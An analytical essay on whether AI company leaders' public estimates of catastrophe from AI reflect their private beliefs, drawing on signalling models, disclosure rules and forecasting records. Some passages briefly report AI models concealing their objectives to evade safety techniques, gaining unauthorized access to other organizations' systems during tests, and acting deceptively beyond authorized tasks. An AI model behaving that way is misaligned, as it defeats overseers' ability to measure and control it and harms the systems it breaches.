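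The model also depends on listeners eventually finding out who was right, but after extinction nobody would be left to credit the leaders who gave high estimates. Estimates can be judged only if humanity survives, and then 2% will look better than 60%. A leader who cared only about his eventual reputation for accuracy would therefore have reason to give a low estimate.

### What does it mean to decline to name a figure?

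Altman, Hassabis and Pichai have all avoided giving a number. In some settings, listeners would be right to assume the worst from such silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why in separate 1981 papers about sellers who can hide information but can't falsify it.

Suppose many companies have certified safety scores, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each can publish its score or say nothing. If buyers assume that a silent company has an average score of 50, every company above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so every company above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the very worst have any reason to stay silent, and buyers can infer that a silent company has a very low score.

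The argument works for certified scores because a company with a score of 30 can't publish a certificate for 80. But a leader who believes the probability of catastrophe is 30% can say "1%" as easily as one who believes it is 1%, and no certificate exists to distinguish them. Leaders with reassuring beliefs therefore can't set themselves apart by speaking, so a leader's silence doesn't necessarily mean they have something to hide.

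A leader may also have innocent reasons for declining to give a number. He may not have one, or he may expect reporters to leave out his conditions and misstate the event he was estimating. When Altman told TMZ that others must be better at statistics, he may have been modest or evasive, and listeners can't tell which from his answer alone.

Farrell and Gibbons suggest a more strategic reason for being vague. They describe a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted and wants both to stay. If he tells them, the loser will leave, but if he says nothing, each may stay in the hope of being chosen. Altman's descriptions of the risk as "very low" and "big enough to take seriously" could work similarly, since the first may reassure a nervous customer and the second a worried researcher, while a number would disappoint one of them.

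A leader's refusal to give a figure could still carry a little information. Suppose 70% of very worried leaders would decline to give one, and 60% of the others would. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.17, or 0.2 bits, which would move a listener from 20% to about 23% confidence that the leader is very worried. But by Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, withholding evidence should count against a company if it is known to have the evidence and could easily show it to outsiders. Such evidence includes test results, incident reports and forecasts that staff wrote down at the time.

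### Statements against interest

Courts and historians have long given extra weight to statements that hurt the person making them. This is reasonable because a speaker with a stake is more willing to say things that help her even if she doesn't believe them, which moves the likelihood ratio for those statements toward 1. The ratio stays high for statements that hurt her, since few people say such things without believing them.

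Suppose a leader is privately either very worried or not, and in public sounds either alarmed or calm. The percentages below are invented, and the last row is for a listener who thinks the leader is as likely to gain from sounding alarmed as from sounding calm.

| The leader gains from | Sounds alarmed if worried | Sounds alarmed if not worried | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sounding calm | 40% | 5% | 8 | 3.0 |
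| sounding alarmed | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| one or the other, unknown | 67.5% | 32.5% | 2.1 | 1.1 |

An alarmed statement carries more than four times as many bits when it goes against the leader's interest. Three listeners who each gave a 20% chance that the leader was very worried would end up at 67%, 28% and 34% after hearing it. All three reasoned correctly from the same words, and they disagree only because they made different assumptions about his stake.

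People who argue about p(doom) are in roughly this position. If Coxon is right that executives soften what they say, Amodei's 25% was a statement against interest and deserves a lot of weight as a report of his belief. If Marx is right that such talk impresses investors, it deserves little weight, and Altman's "very low" is more informative. Neither side can settle the matter by citing the number, because they disagree about how to interpret it.

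Listeners can turn to people who have given up their stake. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, according to Fortune (2026). He no longer had an employer's share price or recruitment to protect, although he still had a reputation, and people who leave a company may have other reasons to criticize it. Listeners can also check whether a leader gives the same figure to audiences that create opposite incentives. A leader who told investors 25% and regulators 2% would clearly be tailoring the answer, but that accusation would be harder to make against one who told both 25%.

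The rule also weakens once speakers know about it. If listeners give more weight to statements against interest, a speaker gains by appearing to make one. A chief executive who says his product might kill everyone seems to be speaking against his own interest. But if Serazio is right, the executive is also telling investors that they can buy a share in one of the most powerful technologies in history.

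## Do the leaders say in public what they believe?

There are three main accounts of how AI leaders' public estimates relate to their beliefs. One, the marketing account, is that warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch or a bid for favorable regulation. Marx and Serazio hold versions of this view. Big Technology's profile of Amodei describes critics who see him as a "doomer" trying to shut out the competition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar charge in June 2025, when he said that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it.

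One view is that the leaders say in public roughly what they think. Hubinger supports at least part of this view, writing that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Coxon thinks the leaders are sincere but sound calmer in public than in private.

| Situation | Marketing | Sincerity | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speaker had a lab | little alarm | as much alarm as the evidence seemed to justify | open alarm |
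| In private | less alarm than in public | the same | more alarm than in public |
| As the company grows | louder warnings | changes only with the evidence | softer warnings |
| In front of officials and investors | whatever helps the company | the same as elsewhere | the softest warnings |

The evidence counts most clearly against the simplest marketing explanation, that leaders invented the fear to sell AI, though a leader can also believe a warning and profit from it. The evidence is much weaker on whether leaders are stating their real level of concern or understating it, and the answer may differ between leaders.

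### Warnings from before there was a lab to promote

In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. Altman was then running Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and OpenAI did not exist until that December. Musk told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that "we are summoning the demon" with AI, nearly nine years before he founded xAI.

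People who invent a fear to sell a product usually have the product first. Even if Altman already hoped to found a lab, a blog post calling its future product the greatest threat to humanity would have been an odd way to prepare for founding it.

Sam Altman was still warning of catastrophe in 2023. That January he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in May he joined Amodei and Hassabis in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month he asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the approach of superintelligence was so far "much less weird than it seems like it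 should be". By July 2026 he was calling the odds of extinction "very low".

Investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion in early 2023 and $300 billion in the spring of 2025. If warnings of extinction helped to sell AI, Altman had much more reason to give them as the valuation rose, but he gave fewer. The understatement account predicts this. But he may also have changed his mind. Between 2015 and 2025 he watched hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without disaster, which might reasonably have reassured him. We can't tell from his public statements which explanation is right.

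Defenders of the marketing account could reply that fear attracts attention to an unknown laboratory, while reassurance suits a company with a mass-market product. That may be true, but if the account fits both loud and quiet warnings, neither is evidence for it.

Leaders at some larger technology companies have dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, said in 2017 that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Meta and Nvidia also need investors to believe that AI is powerful. If talk of extinction reliably persuaded investors of this, both companies would have a reason to encourage it instead of dismissing it.

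The contrast is weaker evidence against the idea that fear is good marketing for Anthropic in particular. The State of AI, a news site, argues that existential risk was for years "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because it set the company apart from its rivals. That strategy works best when rivals don't copy it. The leaders may also all be sincere, since people who fear AI are more likely to found a lab devoted to making it safe. Zuckerberg and Huang have an interest in keeping people calm about AI, so their dismissals need the same scrutiny as Amodei's warnings.

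### Emails from the Musk lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and both sides published old correspondence to support their case. In May 2015, three months after his blog post, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and the next month he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement".

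Other emails show similar worries. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In 2017 two of OpenAI's other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and objected to a structure that could have given him that kind of control. These people expressed their worries in private, which counts against the marketing account. However, much of their fear was about who would control AI, and a dictatorship might count as things going "really, really badly" but not as human extinction.

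Private messages can be sales pitches too. Altman was asking for support from Musk, a rich man known to fear AI, and Musk's complaint accuses Altman of preying on that fear. If Musk is right, Altman expressed alarm in those emails to win his support. The accusation is harder to apply to the blog post, which anyone could read.

The clearest gap between public and private positions in the emails is about openness. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI was then publicly presenting itself as a champion of open research, so its founders were willing to let a useful public message differ from their private plans, at least on that subject.

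Even in private, a leader may state a probability to persuade others rather than to report a belief. In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%", unless it dramatically changed its execution and resources. He was pressing the others to raise billions of dollars a year, and a figure of zero helped his case. The best-known emails contain no comparable figure for catastrophe, so nobody can use them to check a leader's public p(doom). The litigants also chose which messages to publish, and neither side had reason to pick a representative sample.

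### Coxon's claim about executives

Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In his resignation announcement, quoted by PBS News Hour, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by ...". According to Harici, a Turkish news site, he added that executives and senior researchers speak cautiously in public but voice the same fears in private.

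Coxon worked at two of the most important labs, so this testimony deserves some weight. But Coxon wrote of "many" executives, who may or may not include Altman or Amodei. A leader can also choose cautious phrasing without lowering the probability they give. Amodei's "really, really badly" is milder than "everyone dies", but his 25% might still be exactly what he believes.

Two current employees backed Coxon, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that AI developers "believe their technology could cause human extinction". Their posts are good evidence that some senior staff are afraid, but weaker evidence that executives hide how afraid they are, because both men were mainly describing the fear itself.

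If the leaders privately agree with Hubinger, though, Amodei may not be understating anything, because his 25% is compatible with that belief. Altman would be badly understating the risk by calling it "very low". Claiming that the leaders understate the risk is therefore a much more serious accusation against Altman than against Amodei. However, Hubinger works for Amodei's company, and his post isn't evidence of what Altman thinks.

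Critics also accuse Anthropic of being less forthright about risk with governments than in public. Mikhail Samin, writing on a rationalist forum, alleges that co-founder Jack Clark discusses alignment in public but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists when he talks to officials about existential risk. Samin tells readers to ask the officials. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays accusations that Anthropic opposed independent agencies and enforcement before harm occurs, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight.

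These accounts are one-sided, but if they are accurate, they count against the view that the warnings are a bid for strict rules that would shut out competitors. A company with that plan would frighten officials in private and welcome tough enforcement, and the critics say Anthropic did the reverse. The accounts are still consistent with a bid for light rules that the company could help to write.

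### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its main part, the prospectus, includes a list of risks. Investors who lose money can sue over a false statement or an important omission. After Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would describe a product whose makers thought it might end civilization.

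Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of Musk's SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's central sentence on catastrophe in full. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The company did not say whether it shares these concerns. Neither this sentence nor the other passages about catastrophe that ABC News, Ortutay and Mills quote give a probability. Nolan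 (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives a figure of 10 to 25% alongside the warning, but the figure is Amodei's earlier estimate.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company in its S-1 filing. He complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He concludes that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

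The contrast with Amodei's own statements supports him. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Someone who read only the S-1's central sentence would probably be much less alarmed.

Other passages are blunter, and too specific to have been copied from another company's filing. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, as Nolan reports. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

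Still, it is hard to infer private beliefs from a list of risks. Jay Ritter, who studies stock offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks. A company can be sued for leaving out a risk, and adding one takes little work. Directors would be wise to include extinction whether they put its probability at 0.1% or 25%, so its presence in the S-1 is very weak evidence of which they believe.

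The soft wording is also weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because lawyers prefer cautious phrasing whatever their clients think. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, adds that the prospectus covers harms only as possible costs to Anthropic and its shareholders. Shareholders can lose at most their whole investment, whether the company collapses or humanity goes extinct. Mowshowitz is probably right about the impression the prospectus leaves, but the prospectus doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders privately hold a higher estimate than they give in interviews.

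The S-1 is more of a problem for Marx's view that predictions of disaster impress investors, because it was written for investors and described extinction in the mildest terms Anthropic had used all autumn. Anthropic does present itself to investors as the responsible company, and Ortutay notes that it courts business customers in the same way. It seems to be promoting its safety record, whose appeal depends only partly on how frightened people are.

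### What the warnings have cost Anthropic

Anthropic also told investors that its leaders' outspokenness could hurt the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the company's public positions and "statements by our executives" had already attracted criticism "from influential political figures". President Trump had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September. Anthropic listed possible consequences such as investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, but said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy. It also warned that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti reports.

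These warnings suggest that Amodei has something to lose by talking about AI risk, so his statements deserve somewhat more weight than they would if he didn't. How much more is unclear, because the passage groups warnings about safety with Anthropic's other political positions.

The largest known cost came from a different dispute. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, after the company refused to drop restrictions on some military uses. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said in its lawsuit that the government had put hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue at risk. The company was evidently willing to risk a lot of money for a principle, but the principle concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so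 someone who put the probability of extinction at 0.1% could have taken the same stand.

### Figures and words in the labs' risk reports

Labs also publish formal documents about the danger of their models, which describe the risk mostly in words. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, sets out what the industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". In a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage human efforts to control them, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm partly in numbers, as thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

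The "very low" in Anthropic's report doesn't contradict Amodei's 25%, because the report covered particular models that already existed, while Amodei was talking about everything anyone might build later. But the wording in these documents is as hard to check as Altman's "very low".

How much a false statement costs depends on where someone makes it, and on whether it exaggerates the danger or plays it down.

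| Channel | Example | Cost of exaggerating | Cost of playing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Amodei's 25%; Altman's "very low" | small, apart from political criticism | small, unless staff object |
| Private email | Altman to Musk, 2015 | the recipient's trust | the recipient's trust |
| Prospectus | "catastrophic or existential risks" | small | lawsuits from investors |
| Company risk report | "very low, but not completely negligible" | pressure to delay the company's own product | fines, in California |

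The fines come from SB 53, a 2025 California law that bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The law could matter a great deal for a company that hides a bad test result, but it would be difficult to use against a chief executive for a gut feeling about the future, because a prosecutor would have to show that the executive believed something else.

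### What makes an act a costly signal?

Acts can be better evidence of belief than words when someone without the belief would lose too much by doing them. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how this works, using education as his example. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and any other worker 1, because the able ones find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *e* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

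A less able worker who studies ends up with 2 − *e*, which is less than the basic wage of 1 whenever *e* is above 1. An able worker ends up with 2 − *e*/2, which is more than 1 whenever *e* is below 2. If employers require 1.5 units, only able workers will get the degree, so it will identify them even if they learned nothing useful. If the cost were 0.5 for everyone, all workers would get the degree and employers would learn nothing from it. The signal therefore depends on the difference in cost between the two groups.

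Coxon's resignation meets this standard fairly well. He left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". An employee who thought AI was safe would usually have waited the two months. He may have been unhappy at work for other reasons, or wanted the attention and credibility that came with leaving early. He also doesn't think Anthropic is cutting corners on safety now, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He fears that competition will push even careful companies to accept greater risks. Giving up the shares is evidence of his own beliefs, but it doesn't make his claim about executives' beliefs easier to check.

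The leaders could believe their own estimates and still keep building AI, because whether to stop depends on how much difference stopping would make. Critics often take the continued building as proof that the leaders don't believe their numbers, arguing that a person who really expected a 25% chance of disaster would stop. But suppose Amodei believes that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if Anthropic takes part and 27% if it leaves the field to less careful companies. He should then continue, even if he cares only about preventing the catastrophe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable", so he apparently doesn't think that quitting would prevent it.

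We can infer little about a leader's estimate from the fact that he keeps building AI. A leader who puts the risk at 0.1% would keep building for the profits, and so would one who puts it at 25% but cares more about wealth or fame. Continuing to build is stronger evidence against a high estimate if the leader thinks his company is speeding up the race. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, the core of Anthropic's business plan. Someone who is very worried about losing control of AI needs a good reason to pursue that plan, and the only obvious one is the belief that rivals will do it anyway.

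In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

Such a delay puts a lower limit on how much risk a company thinks it is avoiding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting costs $500 million and the company counts a disaster as a loss of $100 billion. If preventing a disaster is the only benefit, waiting makes sense only if it lowers the chance of one by more than 0.5 percentage points. But delaying a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions can also prevent lawsuits and lost customers. If that saves $450 million, the net cost falls to $50 million, and waiting makes sense if it lowers the chance of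 a disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points. The disaster could also be a major cyberattack. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that it takes its alignment tests seriously, but it fits Altman's "very low" as well as it fits a private estimate of 20%.

Amodei and Altman have also called for slower development. Amodei did so in an essay published only weeks before Anthropic filed its S-1 (PBS News, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). An executive who cared only about the share price would probably have chosen another time. But Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, reported in mid-September that the company was still likely to go public that year, so people inside Anthropic may have expected little financial harm from the essay.

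A leader who calls for everyone to slow down gives up little if nobody else agrees. If the others do agree, a company that is ahead may keep its position while spending less. A leader who thinks the risk is tiny could therefore make the same proposal to please regulators or protect the company's position. Slowing down before anyone else does would be much stronger evidence that a leader believes the risk is serious. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will host outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

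Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to bringing the risks of its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in the third version, explaining that the overall risk depends on several developers, not one. A leader who is very worried could accept this argument, since a careful company that falls behind can no longer influence the others, but a leader who isn't worried would also have been glad to drop such a burdensome promise.

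## Are the estimates calibrated, and can anyone tell?

A leader who says exactly what he believes can still be badly wrong. Calibration can be measured only over many forecasts, and human extinction can happen only once. If AI turns out well, that won't disprove Amodei's estimate, since he gave that outcome a 75% chance, and even a catastrophe wouldn't disprove Altman's, since "very low" is not zero.

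A single outcome provides a little evidence. Suppose a worried forecaster puts extinction within ten years at 10% and a calm one puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, the calm forecaster gave that outcome 99.9% and the worried one gave it 90%. The likelihood ratio is 1.11 in favor of the calm forecaster, or 0.15 bits. A listener who had trusted them equally would now favor the calm one by only 53 to 47. Humanity would have to survive 29 separate dangers with the same two forecasts before the ratio reached 20. Extinction would favor the worried forecaster by a ratio of 100, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

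Humanity's survival since 2023 provides even less information, because the leaders who gave high figures expected the danger to come later. Oreskovic reported that when Amodei gave his first estimate, he said existential risks were "not going to happen tomorrow" and lay at the end of AI's exponential growth. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and someone who put it at 0.1% could therefore both have been almost sure that humanity would survive to December 2026.

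Estimates with near deadlines are somewhat easier to check. Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover within a year can be checked in November 2027. But if no takeover happens, the result will favor a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 10% by only 0.14 bits. Forecasts of milder disasters would be more useful, because people would survive to record the outcomes. Scribner reproduces a chart from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI cyberattacks and weapons between 2025 and 2030 at 21%.

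### What became of the leaders' other forecasts?

We can't yet score the leaders' estimates of catastrophe, but we can score some of their other statements about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, has surveyed a panel of experts about AI every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the panel, known as LEAP. Its 339 experts come from industry, universities and policy groups, and they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

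Murphy and colleagues compared the experts' forecasts with the leaders' public claims. Prominent leaders expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave only a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average forecast for a scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant but doesn't transform society was 28%.

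The Forecasting Research Institute also published a list of the leaders' claims with dates. The table below adds Amodei's forecasts about code and shows where each claim stands in December 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI with all the mental abilities of a human.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Latest date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | almost certainly missed for programmers in general |
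| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | roughly true at Anthropic by June 2026, but not everywhere |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI is better than almost all humans at almost all things | end of 2027 | undecided |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI equals Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | 2027 | undecided, but strong in mathematics |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | undecided |
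| Musk, December 2024 | AI surpasses any single human (increasingly likely) | end of 2025 | wrong |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI surpasses all humans combined (about 100%) | 2030 | undecided |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI probably arrives during Trump's second term | January 2029 | undecided |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI arrives in maybe five to ten years | August 2035 | undecided |

Amodei's forecasts about code are the hardest to judge. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve, but he didn't say whose code he meant. Fifteen months later, he told Emily Chang of Bloomberg in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that AI wrote all or almost all of the code at Anthropic. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't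 Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Amodei was right about the direction and roughly right about his own company's timing, but too early for the rest of the industry.

Musk's forecast for 2025 is easier to score. He wrote that AI would probably "superset" the intelligence of any single human, so one important mental task that some person still did better would refute it. Amodei gave an example in the June 2026 interview, half a year after Musk's deadline, when he said that Claude could not yet write better than he could. Amodei's company sells Claude, so he had little reason to understate its abilities.

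The forecast of Nobel-level AI is still open, and Amodei has stated it in several ways. In March 2025 his company told the US government that it expected such systems by 2027. That same month he told the Council on Foreign Relations, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence", that they would take two, three or maybe four years, which allows until 2029. In *The Day After AGI* (2026), a conversation at Davos in January 2026, the moderator asked whether he still stood by 2026 or 2027, and he began by saying that exact dates are always hard to know. In an essay that month, quoted by Axios, he wrote that AI more capable than everyone might be only one to two years away. That would be between January 2027 and January 2028, slightly later than he had said the year before.

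His forecast about jobs has moved in a similar way. In May 2025 he warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment has not reached that level, but the period doesn't end until 2030. When he discussed the loss of entry-level white-collar jobs in January 2026, he again gave a period of one to five years, which would now end in 2031. If the period restarts each time he repeats the forecast, it will never end. When Chang asked about the forecast in June, Amodei said he had always meant it as an order of magnitude for "how crazy things could be", and that he didn't know what would happen.

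Few of these claims come with a probability, and those worded only with "could" or "maybe" can't be scored. Amodei gave a 70 or 80% chance of Nobel-level AI by March 2029. Treated as 75%, his forecast will get a Brier score of about 0.06 if such AI arrives by then and 0.56 if it doesn't, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Musk's "about 100%" will score close to 0 or close to 1.

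### The experts were too slow

LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one when LEAP published the forecast in November 2025. Ten months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

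An early success is consistent with a forecast of 60% by 2040, and gives that forecast a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But 60% spread evenly over fifteen years is only 4% a year, and most of the experts presumably thought the later years more likely than the earlier ones. They also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving the event more than 81% and another quarter giving it less than 30%.

The experts also underestimated AI's progress on hard programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved 3 of the 15, so the leap was smaller than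 it looked.

The leaders therefore deserve some credit for expecting fast progress, but it is hard to say how much, because none of those on the institute's list had named a date for a Millennium Prize Problem. The institute noted that Amodei's talk of Nobel-level AI could imply an early date, but found the implication unclear. The leaders' optimism also doesn't seem to be widely shared in the industry. Forecasts from LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in 7.8% of comparisons, when chance would produce about 5%. However, only 20 of the industry respondents worked for five leading AI companies, so a difference between those companies' staff and everyone else might not have shown up.

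### Famous quotations are a poor sample

The institute chose these claims to show how far the leaders were from its experts, so they aren't typical of the leaders' predictions. Newspapers select in a similar way. Suppose a leader makes 50 forecasts and gets 40 right, but the press repeats only the five most startling, and one of those comes true. Readers will think he is right 20% of the time instead of 80%.

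Leaders can also select by retelling the forecasts that worked. Amodei told Chang that he had long expected Anthropic to overtake its rivals in revenue at about this time, "and indeed it has happened". He may well have expected it, but listeners can't tell how many of his other private expectations failed. His account of a mistake was more revealing. Anthropic had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, and that forecast was too low even though the company had a lot of money at stake in it. Revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone, a pace that would mean eightyfold growth over a full year.

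The claims in the table are also far from independent. Most of them will come true if AI improves quickly and fail if it stalls, so the nine claims are closer to one or two tests than to nine. A fair record would include every forecast a leader made over some period, written down in advance with a probability and a deadline. LEAP keeps such a record for its panel, but nobody has published one for the leaders.

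Even a perfect record of this kind would mostly show how well a leader judges the speed of AI progress. The probability of catastrophe also depends on what powerful AI will do once it exists, and none of the forecasts resolved so far tested that.

### The tournament on threats to humanity

The best evidence on whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to forecasting extinction comes from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their numbers over four stages. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

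The organizers could not reward accuracy about the year 2100 without waiting until then to pay. For questions beyond 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say, and those who come closest earn the reward. The hope is that people who study a question carefully will arrive at similar answers, so that trying to predict their answers is much like trying to predict the truth.

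Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates. Extinction here means AI reduces the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
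| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is over 300 times the superforecasters' figure for 2050 and about nine times the AI experts' figure. But participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some would probably give different answers now.

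Neither group was a random sample. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants described the tournament as slow and demanding, and a commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

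### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups did badly on the AI questions, especially the superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
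|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes followed from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so together they are much weaker evidence than four independent outcomes would be. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply their likelihood ratios to get about 65, or six bits, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

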